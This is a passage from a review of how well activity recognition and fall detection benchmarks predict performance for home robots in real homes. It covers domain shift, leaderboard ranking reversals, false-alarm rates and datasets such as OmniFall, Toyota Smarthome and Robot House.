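Training on labels from 2018 instead of 2020 lowers accuracy on whole actions by 13.6 points, a relative loss of 45%. All four rows use the same test clips, so the gap cannot come from a harder test. Part of it may come from having less training data, since the challenge has 16,115 training actions from 2018 and 26,115 from 2020. But in a separate experiment, the benefit of adding new footage levelled off once about half of it had been added, which suggests that quantity is not the main cause. Adapting the model to unlabelled recordings, which a robot could collect by itself, recovered only 2.2 of the 13.6 points.

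Teams in the challenge had done better by July 2023. Without labels from 2020, the best entry listed in *EPIC-KITCHENS-100 Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Challenge* (2023) reached 30.14% and the runner-up 30.12%. Both scores nearly match the 30.4% the baseline reached with those labels, but the teams probably used stronger models that would have scored above 30.4% if they had been given the labels too.

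It is hard to tell which change caused the drop. Between the two rounds of filming, Damen and colleagues switched to a newer camera with image stabilisation, some participants moved house, and others may have rearranged their cupboards or changed their habits. *SADA* (2023) criticises the dataset for not identifying which kitchens had changed, and proposes a clearer test in which a model learns from kitchens with black worktops and is then tested in the others. A robot that stays in one home with one camera might lose less than 13.6 points. However, a robot across the room lacks the excellent view of the hands that a head-mounted camera has.

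### Does the best model stay the best?

A leaderboard may still rank models correctly even when they all lose accuracy, and for still images it often does. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) mentions a kitchen robot that has to work in different homes as one motive for the study. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and tested them both on held-out images from the training source and on images from a different source or with added distortions. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the models usually lay close to a straight line.

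The line appears after a probit transformation, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a normal distribution below which that share of the distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. With Φ⁻¹ for this transformation, the relationship is:

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(in-domain accuracy) + b

If a is 0.7 and b is zero, a model with 95% in-domain accuracy scores about 87.5% out of domain, and one with 90% scores about 81.5%. Both lose accuracy, but the better model stays ahead, as it will whenever a is positive and the models lie close to the line.

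Miller and colleagues measured how closely the models fit the line using R², which is 1 if every model lies exactly on it. R² was 0.996 for 219 models on a re-collected test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Of the cases they classed as linear, the fit was loosest for naming animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at new locations, where the angle, lighting and background all differed. This is also the case most like a robot entering a new home. R² was 0.88 for pretrained models and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

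To explain the line, they analysed a simple case with two classes of points, each forming a round cloud in a high-dimensional space. The shift moves the clouds' centres and changes their spread. If the direction of the move is unrelated to the models, it affects all linear classifiers in nearly the same way, and their accuracies fall on a line. In this account, the models' order may change when a shift affects something that some models rely on more than others, or when it changes the shape of the clouds. The second condition may explain why R² was only 0.44 for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but 0.93 for noise with the same statistical structure as the photographs.

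Other exceptions are more worrying. Miller and colleagues also tested models that detect tumours in tissue images. Models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals in their training data had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at a new hospital. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that the correlation can even become negative when the training data are noisy and contain many features that are irrelevant to the label. They found that this can also happen when models can use shortcuts, which are common in action recognition datasets. The video network showed such a reversal when it beat a pose model on K400 but lost to it on mimed actions.

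No study seems to have repeated the experiment with hundreds of video models, and results from smaller studies conflict. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* reports that models with higher clean accuracy were also more robust to damaged timing. *MATA* (2026), which introduces a method for learning actions from a single example clip, reports that the method's advantage on clean clips persists under noise, blur, compression and changes in brightness, and when up to five of eight frames are missing. On K400, the two transformers that Schiappa and colleagues tested led on clean clips and stayed ahead under noise, blur, compression and camera motion, but SlowFast fell from the middle of the group to last under noise.

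The order did not survive on SSv2. These approximate accuracies follow from the robustness scores of Schiappa and colleagues:

| Model | Clean | Noise | Camera motion | Frame timing and order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 63% | 14% | 37% | 31% |
| I3D | 62% | 25% | 40% | 31% |
| X3D | 61% | 41% | 41% | 38% |
| TimeSformer | 56% | 34% | 44% | 45% |

TimeSformer ranks last on clean clips but first in the two rightmost columns. The last column is weak evidence, because reversing a clip can change its correct label, and a model that relies less on frame order will lose less accuracy. The camera-motion column doesn't have this problem. A developer who chose SlowFast for its clean score would have had the least accurate of the four models when the camera was shaking or tilted. However, the comparison covers only four models, and the top three are nearly tied on clean clips.

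New people and kitchens had a milder effect. Damen and colleagues report the accuracy of five models on the whole EPIC-KITCHENS-100 test set and on the part with three people who were absent from training. Subtracting that part from the total gives the accuracy for familiar people:

| Model | Familiar people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| TSM | 40.5% | 30.6% |
| SlowFast | 40.3% | 29.3% |
| TBN | 38.3% | 29.3% |
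| TRN | 37.8% | 29.7% |
| TSN | 36.4% | 27.4% |

Every model lost between 8 and 11 points. The best and the worst kept their places, but SlowFast's 2.5-point lead over TRN disappeared. Small differences in the right-hand column mean little because it covers only three new people. So a leaderboard may help a developer avoid a clearly weaker model for use with new people, but a lead of two or three points is not a good reason to choose one model over another.

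A developer could check whether the leaderboard's order is likely to hold in real homes without labelling much footage. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) looks at how often two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. Where accuracies followed a tight line, the rates of agreement between pairs of models did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. Agreement rates fit a line only weakly when accuracies did. A developer could therefore run a dozen candidate models on unlabelled recordings from several homes and plot their agreement there against their agreement on the benchmark. A scattered plot would be a reason to distrust the leaderboard's order. The evidence for this method comes from datasets such as CIFAR-10, so someone would first have to confirm on labelled home video that it works for actions.

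## Staged falls and real accidents: OmniFall

The action itself can also differ between a test set and a home, just as the camera and the kitchen can. Fall detection is the clearest case. Real falls are rare and unplanned, so most developers train and test their detectors on recordings of healthy volunteers falling on purpose. In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) measured how well models trained on such recordings recognise real accidents. The figures below come from their 2026 revision of the benchmark.

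### What OmniFall contains

OmniFall has staged, real and synthetic parts. OF-Staged combines eight public datasets of acted falls and everyday movements, with 101 people and about 14 hours of video. OF-In-the-Wild has 2.65 hours of real accidents in 818 videos. Schneider and colleagues took them from OOPS, a collection of web videos in which something goes wrong, and kept only clips with a clearly visible fall. OF-Synthetic has 12,000 five-second clips made with Wan 2.2, a video generator. The prompts vary the person's age, build and ethnicity, the place, the camera position and the cause of the fall. They also had to specify expressions such as "startled", because the generator tended to show people smiling as they fell.

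The original datasets had incompatible labels. Some distinguished only falls from everything else, while others listed several household activities. Ten annotators therefore relabelled all the videos frame by frame with 16 classes. Nine are movements, such as "fall", "lie down" and "stand up". Six are static postures, such as "fallen", "lying" and "sitting", and the last is "other". In the main tests, a model receives segments cut at the annotators' boundaries and assigns a class to each.

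### Why "fallen" is a separate label

OmniFall defines a fall as an uncontrolled descent. "Fallen" begins when the momentum of the fall is spent and the person is on the ground or a mattress. "Lying" means resting after lying down intentionally.

Medical professionals told Schneider and colleagues that the distinction between "fall" and "fallen" was clinically essential, because much of the danger comes from lying on the floor for a long time without help. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) cites a study of people over 90 in which about 80% of those who fell were at least once unable to get up without help. Over 80% of the falls happened when the person was alone, and in most cases nobody used the call alarm. A system that recognises the fallen state can still send for help after missing the fall. This matters especially for a robot, which will often be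 in another room when somebody falls.

A robot that confuses "fallen" with "lying" can leave a fallen person on the floor or raise an alarm when someone is napping or doing yoga. The two labels differ in what happened earlier, and the evidence of that may no longer be visible. Schneider and colleagues gave language models two-second clips, and a clip from the middle of a long spell on the floor doesn't show how the person got there. The model has to guess from the person's limb positions, location and any movement. Some of these clips may be ambiguous even to a careful human observer, and a robot might do better to ask the person than to pick a label.

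### From staged falls to genuine accidents

Schneider and colleagues trained the same model, VideoMAE, separately on seven of the staged datasets. VideoMAE is a video transformer with 87 million parameters, and this version had already learned from K400. They then tested each trained model on new people from its own dataset and on the genuine accidents. The eighth staged dataset has only one actor, so they could not test on new people from it. The table gives the F1 scores in per cent:

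| Training set | Fall, same dataset | Fall, accidents | Fallen, same dataset | Fallen, accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le2i | 100 | 58.8 | 97.7 | 33.1 |
| CMDFall | 93.0 | 52.3 | 90.9 | 16.6 |
| GMDCSA24 | 74.3 | 47.0 | 86.7 | 17.7 |
| EDF | 100 | 24.8 | 78.8 | 21.0 |
| UP-Fall | 72.9 | 16.9 | 57.1 | 3.2 |
| OCCU | 94.1 | 14.5 | 100 | 2.7 |
| CaucaFall | 90.0 | 13.8 | 100 | 16.2 |

Every score dropped by at least 27 points on real accidents. The models trained on Le2i and EDF both had perfect fall scores on the test people in their own datasets, but one scored 58.8 on accidents and the other 24.8.

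The F1 scores combine two kinds of failure, missed falls and false alarms. The models trained on UP-Fall, EDF, OCCU and CaucaFall detected at most 16% of the real falls, but they wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the other segments as falls. They had learned a narrow definition of a fall, which few segments matched. The model trained on CMDFall detected 51% of the real falls but wrongly flagged 13% of the other segments.

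The rank correlation between the two fall columns is about 0.34, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. For "fallen" it is about −0.22. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.79 with seven data points. Leaving out Le2i alone reduces the 0.34 to 0.03. The "same dataset" scores are also hard to compare because they come from seven tests of unequal difficulty, three of which (GMDCSA24, EDF and OCCU) contain only one person.

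The results for CMDFall, the largest of the staged datasets, form a small leaderboard of six models. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B are vision-language models that Schneider and colleagues used zero-shot, meaning without any training for this task:

| Model | Fall F1, CMDFall test | Fall F1, accidents |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE trained on CMDFall | 93.0 | 52.3 |
| VideoMAE trained on all staged data | 93.0 | 61.2 |
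| VideoMAE trained on staged and synthetic data | 92.6 | 65.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, zero-shot | 81.7 | 68.0 |
| VideoMAE trained on synthetic data | 66.1 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | 65.4 | 67.8 |

A developer who picked the top model on CMDFall could have ended up with the worst of the six on real accidents. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is about −0.7. The top three models on CMDFall had trained on its recordings, which gave them an advantage on its test, but most entries on a public leaderboard have the same advantage. The results show that a 27-point lead on a staged test can disappear on real accidents, but six models, four of them versions of VideoMAE, are too few to show that staged tests usually reverse the order.

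### Remedies in the training data

Training on all the staged data instead of CMDFall alone raised fall F1 on accidents from 52.3 to 61.2, and fallen F1 from 16.6 to 39.4. Footage grew by only about a quarter, from 49.8 to 61.5 hours counting all camera angles, so Schneider and colleagues attribute most of the gain to variety. The results for single datasets fit this explanation. A model trained on Le2i, which has under an hour of video but four environments, did better than one trained on CMDFall, which has seven hours and 50 people. Training on GMDCSA24, which has less than half an hour of video from three homes, also worked far better than training on UP-Fall, which has 4.6 hours from one laboratory.

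Training on synthetic clips alone gave scores of 64.2 for "fall" and 42.3 for "fallen". Synthetic clips have an advantage over staged recordings for "fallen" because many show people staying on the ground, whereas actors tend to get up immediately. But both the synthetic clips and the accident videos include many outdoor scenes, which no staged dataset has. Schneider and colleagues say this similarity partly explains the synthetic data's success, so the benefit may be smaller for a robot used only indoors. A model trained on synthetic young and middle-aged adults missed markedly more falls when tested on toddlers, children and people over 65.

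Adding real accidents to the staged and synthetic training data helped more. With a tenth of OF-In-the-Wild, about 80 videos, fall F1 rose from 65.6 to 76.0 and fallen F1 from 41.0 to 53.6. Some of this gain probably comes from learning what OOPS videos look like, but a few dozen recordings from the intended setting may still help a developer more than thousands of artificial ones.

These scores depend on somebody having already cut the video in the right places. Schneider and colleagues also tested a model that had to find the segment boundaries itself. They counted a segment as correct only if it had the right label and overlapped enough with the annotated one. F1 was 72% to 78% on data like the model's training data. On the accident videos, it was 20% after training on staged data and 29% after training on staged and synthetic data.

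### Zero-shot models and people on the floor

The two zero-shot models matched the trained ones on falls but did worse on the fallen state. On the latter, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 29.2 and InternVL3.5-8B 31.0, against 42.3 for VideoMAE trained on synthetic clips. The zero-shot models labelled 95% to 97% of the fallen people in UP-Fall as "lying" instead of "fallen", and got fewer than 3% right in CMDFall. Schneider and colleagues conclude that recognising the fallen state requires training for the task.

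Their own experiments with prompts weaken that conclusion. In ordinary English, a person who has fallen and can't get up is also lying on the floor, and the main prompt listed the labels without explaining them. When they added definitions to a basic prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B's fallen F1 rose from 21.6 to about 45, higher than that of any model trained only on staged or synthetic data. Its fall F1 hardly changed. Telling the model that it was a fall-detection specialist had a similar effect on fallen F1 but also produced many more false fall labels. Schneider and colleagues compared the prompts on the accident videos themselves, so the best result is probably slightly too high. Still, a good part of the confusion seems to come from the prompt's wording.

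Model size did not reliably predict performance. The 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 scored 40.2 on the fallen state, well above the 8-billion version. None of the models tested had more than 8 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the largest models of 2026. An F1 of 45 is still low. With definitions in the prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised less than 38% of the fallen segments.

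### How many alarms would be real

Falls are so rare at home that even high specificity leaves mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot classifies 1,000 non-fall segments a day, about one for each waking minute, and the person falls once in 30 days. The table applies the CMDFall model's two sets of scores to this home:

| | With its CMDFall scores | With its accident scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.2% | 51.1% |
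| Specificity | 99.3% | 86.9% |
| False alarms per day | 7 | 131 |
| False alarms in 30 days | 210 | 3,930 |
| Expected real alarms in 30 days | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.43% (1 in about 230) | 0.013% (1 in about 7,700) |

The general formula, where p is the share of segments that are falls, is:

share of real alarms = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

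In this home, p is about 1 in 30,000. It is far higher in the test sets, where the published scores imply that falls make up roughly an eighth of the CMDFall segments and nearly a quarter of the accident segments. This is why about 95% of the model's alarms were real on CMDFall and about 54% on the accident videos. F1 also depends on this share, so the test scores don't apply to a home where falls are rare.

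One fall a month is also a high rate. Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, estimated that recording 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of monitoring. At one fall per 1,000 days, even the better-scoring model would raise about 7,700 false alarms for each fall it detected.

The model would need a specificity of about 99.997% to limit false alarms to one a month. *MicroNAS* (2025) makes a similar calculation for a wearable fall detector developed with laboratory data. The detector would catch 97 of 100 falls, but someone who wore it for 16 hours a day and moved for two of those hours would get 936 false alarms a day.

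The example treats each wrong segment as a separate alarm. In practice errors come in bursts, and software can merge a burst into one alarm. How much the remaining alarms matter depends on how the robot responds to them. People probably wouldn't mind if it made seven short detours a day to look around a door, but they would soon switch it off if it made seven unnecessary phone calls a day to a relative.

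### Ordinary days and real falls

The two specificities in the table come from scripted activities (99.3%) and accident videos (86.9%), not ordinary life at home. Schneider and colleagues chose the accident videos because each one shows a fall, so the non-fall segments are the moments just before and after an accident. Many of the videos show sports or falls from a height, and they acknowledge that such spectacular accidents are overrepresented compared with the stumbles common in elderly care. Somebody reading in an armchair is probably easier to classify than these segments, but a home robot will often have a worse view than the videos, in which the fall is always clearly visible. Adding more accident videos would not establish how many false alarms a model would raise on a day when nobody falls.

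Studies with body-worn sensors have come closer to answering this. Bagalà and colleagues ran 13 published algorithms on recordings of 29 real falls. On average the algorithms detected 57% of the falls, and they raised between 3 and 85 false alarms a day in recordings from three people. The algorithm that best balanced sensitivity and specificity had scored 100% on both in simulated falls, but in the real ones it had 83% sensitivity and 97% specificity, with about five false alarms a day. Like most of the others, it used thresholds for how hard a person hits the ground and whether they end up lying flat. In the real falls, people landed on beds, against walls or on their knees. Nearly all of those recorded had progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare disease that affects balance, so the figures may differ for other older people.

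Training on real falls has helped, but false alarms remain frequent. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) used 143 falls from 40 people and 180 hours of ordinary daytime activity. The best method detected more than 80% of the falls and raised 0.56 false alarms an hour, or about seven in a 12-hour day. The 180 hours contained 20,783 windows with enough movement to need classifying, so the method's specificity was roughly 99.5%. In this case, real recordings gave about as many false alarms as the example that used CMDFall's specificity.

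Palmerini and colleagues also cite two tests of finished devices. One device detected only 25% of real falls, although its manufacturer reported that it detected about 94% of simulated ones. The other, a pendant worn by nursing-home residents, detected 19% of real falls.

Scores can change even when the recordings and trained models stay the same. In *costream*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025) compared five methods on real falls in two ways. In the usual test, each method classified windows already cut from the recording. In the streaming test, it had to find the fall in 20 minutes of continuous data, and alarms less than a minute apart counted as one. QUANT had the highest average in both tests. However, the best method differed between the tests in 6 of 20 comparisons, and two methods that tied for second place on cut windows were seven points apart on the stream. Methods that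 raised their false alarms in bursts gained the most from streaming, because each burst counted as only one error.

In the streaming test, QUANT detected 75% of the falls at its standard threshold, with 0.35 false alarms an hour. At a much lower threshold it detected 94%, but false alarms rose to 3.41 an hour. A leaderboard score usually describes performance at only one threshold, so it doesn't show how false alarms increase as the detector is made more sensitive.

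Two other wearable systems had fewer false alarms. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (2017) reports a detector trained on laboratory falls that imitated the most common circumstances of older people's falls, and it caught 8 of 10 real ones. The phone system in *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* caught 27 of 37 falls over 2,070 days. It registered 72 fall-related events in total, so at most 45 were false alarms. The table converts all the rates to 24 hours of recording:

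| Source | Real falls | Falls detected | False alarms per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagalà and colleagues, 13 algorithms | 29 | 57% on average | 3 to 85 |
| *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* | 10 | 80% | 1.2 to 3.6 |
| Palmerini and colleagues, best method | 143 | over 80% | 13 |
| Aderinola and colleagues, QUANT | 124 | 75% | 8 |
| *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* | 37 | 73% | at most 0.05 |

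The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the people, the hours of the day and the way of counting alarms all differ. The phone system ignored impacts below a fixed threshold, which probably kept false alarms low but also caused six of its ten missed falls. Aderinola and colleagues' recordings all cover the time around a fall, so their rate may not apply to ordinary days. Each system missed between about a fifth and nearly half of the real falls.

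Cameras and other room sensors have produced less evidence of this kind. *Evaluation of Kinect 3D Sensor for Healthcare Imaging* reports that Stone and Skubic monitored older people's homes with depth cameras for several months and detected 98% of falls, with one false alarm a month. This is encouraging, but a stuntman performed all but nine of the falls. The system missed some falls that were far from the camera or partly hidden, and both conditions would be common for a robot. *TaFall* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.00126% for a thermal sensor in long-term use, as measured by its developers. This rate means little without the number of decisions the sensor made. It would produce about one false alarm a day at one decision per second, but about one every 80 days at 1,000 decisions a day.

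Many developers still don't test their fall detectors in homes. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (2026) lists a wearable from 2025 with 100% accuracy, based on 35 falls acted out by seven people.

Junca and Junca tested the same fall detectors on thermal video from a laboratory and from a home. The laboratory falls came from a public dataset, and the home recordings came from a prototype made by their own company, Senecta. They used staged laboratory falls to train a conventional detector and tune a simpler rule. On new people in the laboratory, the trained detector detected 100% of the falls and the rule detected 94%, and each wrongly flagged 1.1% of the other clips. In an occupied room, they wrongly flagged 11% and 19% of the clips of ordinary living, or 14 and 24 false alarms a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a multimodal language model used zero-shot,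 detected 69% of the laboratory falls but raised no false alarms in 76 hours at home. The laboratory test correctly predicted which system would raise the fewest false alarms at home, but not how large the difference would be.

The home test covered only one room, and 76 hours without a false alarm are still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2 false alarms a day. All the falls were staged, and Gemini detected four of the nine that happened in the camera's view. It missed most of the others because one sentence in the prompt told it not to count people who go out of view. Without that sentence, it detected all nine, but it also reported a fall both times somebody deliberately lay down on the floor.

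Junca and Junca asked Gemini only whether an upright person had collapsed. When they gave it 22 clips that began with somebody already on the floor after a fall, it reported no fall in any of them. A robot coming from another room would also find the person already on the floor.

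## Datasets filmed in homes and from robots: Toyota Smarthome, ETRI-Activity3D and Robot House

Some researchers have designed test sets around homes and robots instead of uploaded videos. *Toyota Smarthome* (Das, Dai and colleagues, 2019) shows older people going about an ordinary day in an apartment fitted with several cameras. *ETRI-Activity3D* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) contains videos of older and younger adults, filmed from the height of a care robot. *RHM* (Bamorovat Abadi, Shahabian Alashti and colleagues, 2023) was recorded at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House with four cameras, one of them on a moving robot.

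| | Toyota Smarthome | ETRI-Activity3D | Robot House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 16,115 | 112,620 | 6,701 from each camera |
| Activities | 31 | 55 | 14 |
| People | 18, aged 60 to 80 | 50 aged 64 to 88, 50 in their twenties | 1 |
| Behaviour | Unscripted | Requested activities, done largely in each person's own way | Requested activities |
| Cameras | 7 fixed | 8, at robot height | 3 fixed, 1 on a robot |

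### An unscripted day in one apartment

Each Smarthome participant spent eight hours in the apartment, which had cameras in the kitchen, dining room and living room. Participants knew about the cameras but not the study's purpose. Das and colleagues gave them no script and labelled their activities afterwards. In NTU RGB+D, by contrast, actors followed strict instructions in laboratory rooms and faced the cameras. Smarthome's participants are sometimes far from the camera or partly hidden, and their activities last from a couple of seconds to a few minutes. Some labels differ only in the object used, such as drinking from a cup, a can or a bottle.

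Das and colleagues tested their own model, which uses a person's pose to decide which parts of a video matter most. For people not in its training data, it labelled 92.2% of clips correctly in NTU RGB+D and 75.3% in Smarthome. The official Smarthome score is lower, at 54.2%, because it is a balanced accuracy, which gives every activity equal weight, and the model was evidently much worse at less common activities.

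Smarthome has three official tests. In the cross-subject test, models learn from 11 people and have to label clips of the other seven. The two cross-view tests use clips from one dining-room camera. For one of them, models learn only from another camera in the same room, and for the other, they learn from five cameras around the apartment. Das and colleagues report these balanced accuracies:

| Model | New people | New camera, one training camera | New camera, five training cameras |
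|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues' model | 54.2% | 35.2% | 50.3% |
| I3D with a non-local module | 53.6% | 34.3% | 43.9% |
| I3D | 53.4% | 34.9% | 45.1% |
| LSTM, using only body joints | 42.5% | 13.4% | 17.2% |
| Dense trajectories | 41.9% | 20.9% | 23.7% |

Every model did worse with a new camera than with new people, even though the cross-view tests should be easier. They cover only 19 of the 31 activities, and the same people can appear in the training and test clips. On NTU RGB+D, which was filmed in a laboratory, Das and colleagues' model did better with a new camera (94.6%) than with new people (92.2%). A high cross-view score from a laboratory is therefore poor evidence that a model can cope with a new viewpoint in a home.

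Training the same model on footage from five cameras instead of one raised its score by 15 points, partly because the five cameras also provided more clips. Any developer can film from many positions, but a moving robot will still see people from places where no training camera stood.

The change of camera also affected the ranking. On new people, the LSTM, a network that follows the positions of body joints over time, narrowly beat dense trajectories, an older method based on hand-designed motion features. With a new camera, the LSTM scored 6.5 to 7.5 points below dense trajectories. Adding the non-local module, which relates distant parts of a video to each other, slightly raised I3D's score on new people but slightly lowered it with a new camera.

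These scores are from 2019, and newer models have very likely passed them, but later studies don't all use the same tests. *UNIK* (2021), which introduces a skeleton-based model, uses all three. *A Large-scale Study of Spatiotemporal Representation Learning with a New Benchmark* (2023) uses only the cross-subject test, so its Smarthome results don't show whether models do worse with new cameras.

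All three tests also use clips already cut to a single activity. *Toyota Smarthome Untrimmed* (Dai, Das and colleagues, 2020) uses long, uncut videos, so a model also has to find where each activity begins and ends.

### Older and younger people

Before filming, Jang and colleagues visited 53 people over the age of 70 at home and noted what they did from morning to night. They drew 52 of the 55 activities in ETRI-Activity3D from these visits. The other three are gestures towards a robot: waving, beckoning and pointing. They filmed in an apartment, with cameras 70 and 120 centimetres above the floor and 1.5 to 3.5 metres from the person. In small rooms such as the kitchen and bathroom, some clips show people from behind, because a robot might have to stand behind them.

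The cross-subject test covers 33 of the 100 participants. Jang and colleagues' own network scored 90.6% using only skeletons and 93.7% using skeletons and video. These scores are far above those on Smarthome, although ETRI-Activity3D has more activities to distinguish. They are probably higher because participants performed requested activities within a few metres of the camera.

Jang and colleagues also list the cross-subject scores of nine skeleton-based methods on both NTU RGB+D and their own dataset, which gives a small test of whether a laboratory ranking holds in an apartment. The rank correlation is 0.70, so methods that did better in the laboratory tended to do better in the apartment. But ST-GCN rose from eighth place to fourth, and Ensem-NN fell from third to sixth. Jang and colleagues' own method came first on both datasets, and without it the correlation is 0.57, which could be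 chance with only eight methods. The two datasets are also quite similar, since people in both acted out requested activities in front of the same type of depth camera.

The experiment with the clearest lesson for home robots compared age groups. Jang and colleagues trained their network on older people, on younger people or on a mixture, with 33 or 34 people each time:

| Training data | Tested on older people | Tested on younger people |
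|---|---|---|
| Older people | 87.7% | 69.0% |
| Younger people | 74.9% | 85.0% |
| Both | 84.8% | 82.1% |

When tested on older people, the network trained on people in their twenties made about twice as many errors as the one trained on older people (25.1% against 12.3%). The network received only the positions of body joints, so clothes, faces and furniture cannot explain the difference. Older participants' clips were about 40% longer on average and varied more in length, and their joints moved less from one frame to the next.

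The test included only 16 older people, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but this is much better evidence on age than the 47 clips in UCF101-DS. Training on the mixed set lowered accuracy by only about three points in each age group. A developer may therefore not need a dataset devoted to older people, provided the training set includes enough of them, which a single top-1 score on a leaderboard doesn't show.

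### What the robot's own camera sees

Robot House makes it possible to compare cameras directly, because all four recorded the same performances at the same time. Two were on opposite walls, one was a fisheye camera on the ceiling, and one was on a Fetch robot. The 14 activities, which include walking, drinking, climbing stairs and opening a can, come from research on what people need to be able to do to live independently. Bamorovat Abadi and colleagues trained five models separately for each camera and set the top-1 accuracies beside published K400 scores:

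| Model | Robot | Front wall | Back wall | Ceiling | K400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 62.0% | 69.0% | 69.3% | 69.7% | 74.4% |
| SlowFast, 101 layers | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.4% | 61.8% | 77.9% |
| R2+1D | 55.6% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 64.7% | 72.0% |
| C3D | 55.5% | 70.3% | 69.5% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| SlowFast, 50 layers | 55.2% | 62.3% | 63.6% | 60.7% | 77.0% |

All five models did worst with the robot's camera. The gap between the robot's camera and the front camera ranged from 14.8 points for C3D to 0.8 points for the larger SlowFast. With 1,347 test clips, a 0.8-point gap is too small to distinguish from chance.

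Bamorovat Abadi and colleagues blame the robot's movement. As evidence, they report that neighbouring frames shared the least information in the robot's videos for nearly every activity, though they checked only one video per activity. Movement may not be the whole explanation. *RH-HAR-SK*, which adds skeleton data to the Robot House recordings, notes that the robot often fails to capture the entire scene, and a steadier camera would not help if the person's hands were out of view.

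Even the robot's best score, 62%, comes from a fairly easy test. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, only one person could perform the activities, so the models were trained and tested on the same person in the same house.

K400 scores predicted these results poorly. Their rank correlation is 0.2 with the robot-view scores and −0.9 with the front-view scores, where the order is almost reversed. But Bamorovat Abadi and colleagues trained every model from scratch on 4,278 clips per camera, a tiny fraction of the K400 training set, and the SlowFast networks may need more data than that. A developer would normally start from a model pretrained on a large dataset, and such models could rank differently.

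A fixed camera in the room might make up for the robot's poor view. Bamorovat Abadi, Shahabian Alashti and colleagues tested this in *Robotic Vision and Multi-View Synergy*, using models that process two videos at once. Their version of C3D scored 54.9% when both videos came from the robot and 71.1% when one came from the front camera. The same model scored 68.1% with the front camera alone, so most of that gain was available without the robot. Across three models, three fixed cameras and both orders of input, the two cameras together beat the fixed camera alone in only two of 18 combinations.

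### What RoboCup@Home scores instead

A competition with real robots could test activity recognition on more people and in unfamiliar rooms. The rulebooks that Shahabian Alashti and colleagues reviewed in 2021 contain few activity recognition tasks. Robots had to notice somebody waving, pointing or nodding, a crowd blocking the way, or a person dropping litter. Falls appeared in an emergency task in 2014 and a nursing task in 2015. Most of the other tasks involved interacting with people and recognizing objects. The best score in 2017 and 2018 on the general-purpose task that included describing a person was 70 out of 250.

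Most of these signals come at a known moment, so a robot waiting for a wave only has to detect whether one occurred. At home, it would have to distinguish many activities over several hours, without advance notice of when the next one will start.

A drawback of the dedicated task that Shahabian Alashti and colleagues proposed is that teams need a robot to take part. *Human activity recognition in RoboCup@home* (Shahabian Alashti, Bamorovat Abadi and colleagues), another version of the proposal, suggests an accompanying online simulation to reduce the cost.

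### PovNet+: recognising activities done in an unusual way

In *PovNet+*, Robinson, Pashangpour and colleagues (2026) tested their recognition system both on a dataset and on a robot with people in front of it. The robot is meant to offer help without being asked, so it has to distinguish between familiar activities, new ones, and familiar ones that are going wrong.

PovNet+ combines video, the positions of 19 body joints and the locations of household objects. It first discards movements that are smaller or larger than those in its training activities. This keeps fidgeting from counting as an activity, but it might also make the robot ignore somebody who stops moving halfway through getting dressed. The system then turns the remaining clips into points in an abstract space, where clips of the same activity lie close together, and calculates a score for how unusual each new clip is:

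S = (D_min / D_k) × (1 / var_k)

D_min is the distance from the new point to the centre of the nearest activity, k. D_k is the average distance of that activity's known examples from that centre, and var_k is their variance. A clip of someone washing their hands in the usual way should get a low score. The robot stores each person's scores, so it can compare a performance with that person's habits.

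Robinson and colleagues trained PovNet+ and five other methods on older people performing 11 of the activities in ETRI-Activity3D. They tested them on new people from that dataset and then on four people in a different room, which was furnished like a home. The table gives the F1 scores in per cent:

| Method | New people in ETRI-Activity3D | New people in a new room |
|---|---|---|
| PovNet+ | 86.5 | 23.9 |
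| POVNet, its predecessor | 84.9 | 14.7 |
| MSAF | 84.5 | 6.4 |
| SlowFast | 83.6 | 16.6 |
| mmaction2 | 82.3 | 10.7 |
| ST-GCN | 74.2 | 14.6 |

PovNet+ stayed in first place but lost more than 60 points. MSAF dropped from third place to last. SlowFast labelled over half the clips in the new room as "taking medicine", so a robot that used it to track someone's pills could have recorded many doses that nobody took.

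Besides using a new room, Robinson and colleagues used different software to track the body, left the beginning and end of each activity in the clips, and let people appear in different parts of the picture. Three areas of the room (a sink, a table and a coat rack) were always visible, so the background gave little hint about the activity. A robot would face most of these changes in a real home, but the experiment can't show which of them made recognition worse.

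The model had a considerable advantage in the robot trials. Robinson and colleagues had fine-tuned it on clips from the new room, and they ran the trials there after moving the objects closer together and adding clutter. Ten graduate students took part. The robot, Leia, stood on a counter at about eye level with a clear view of them. It recognised 96 of 120 familiar activities and identified 24 of 30 new ones as new, 80% in both cases.

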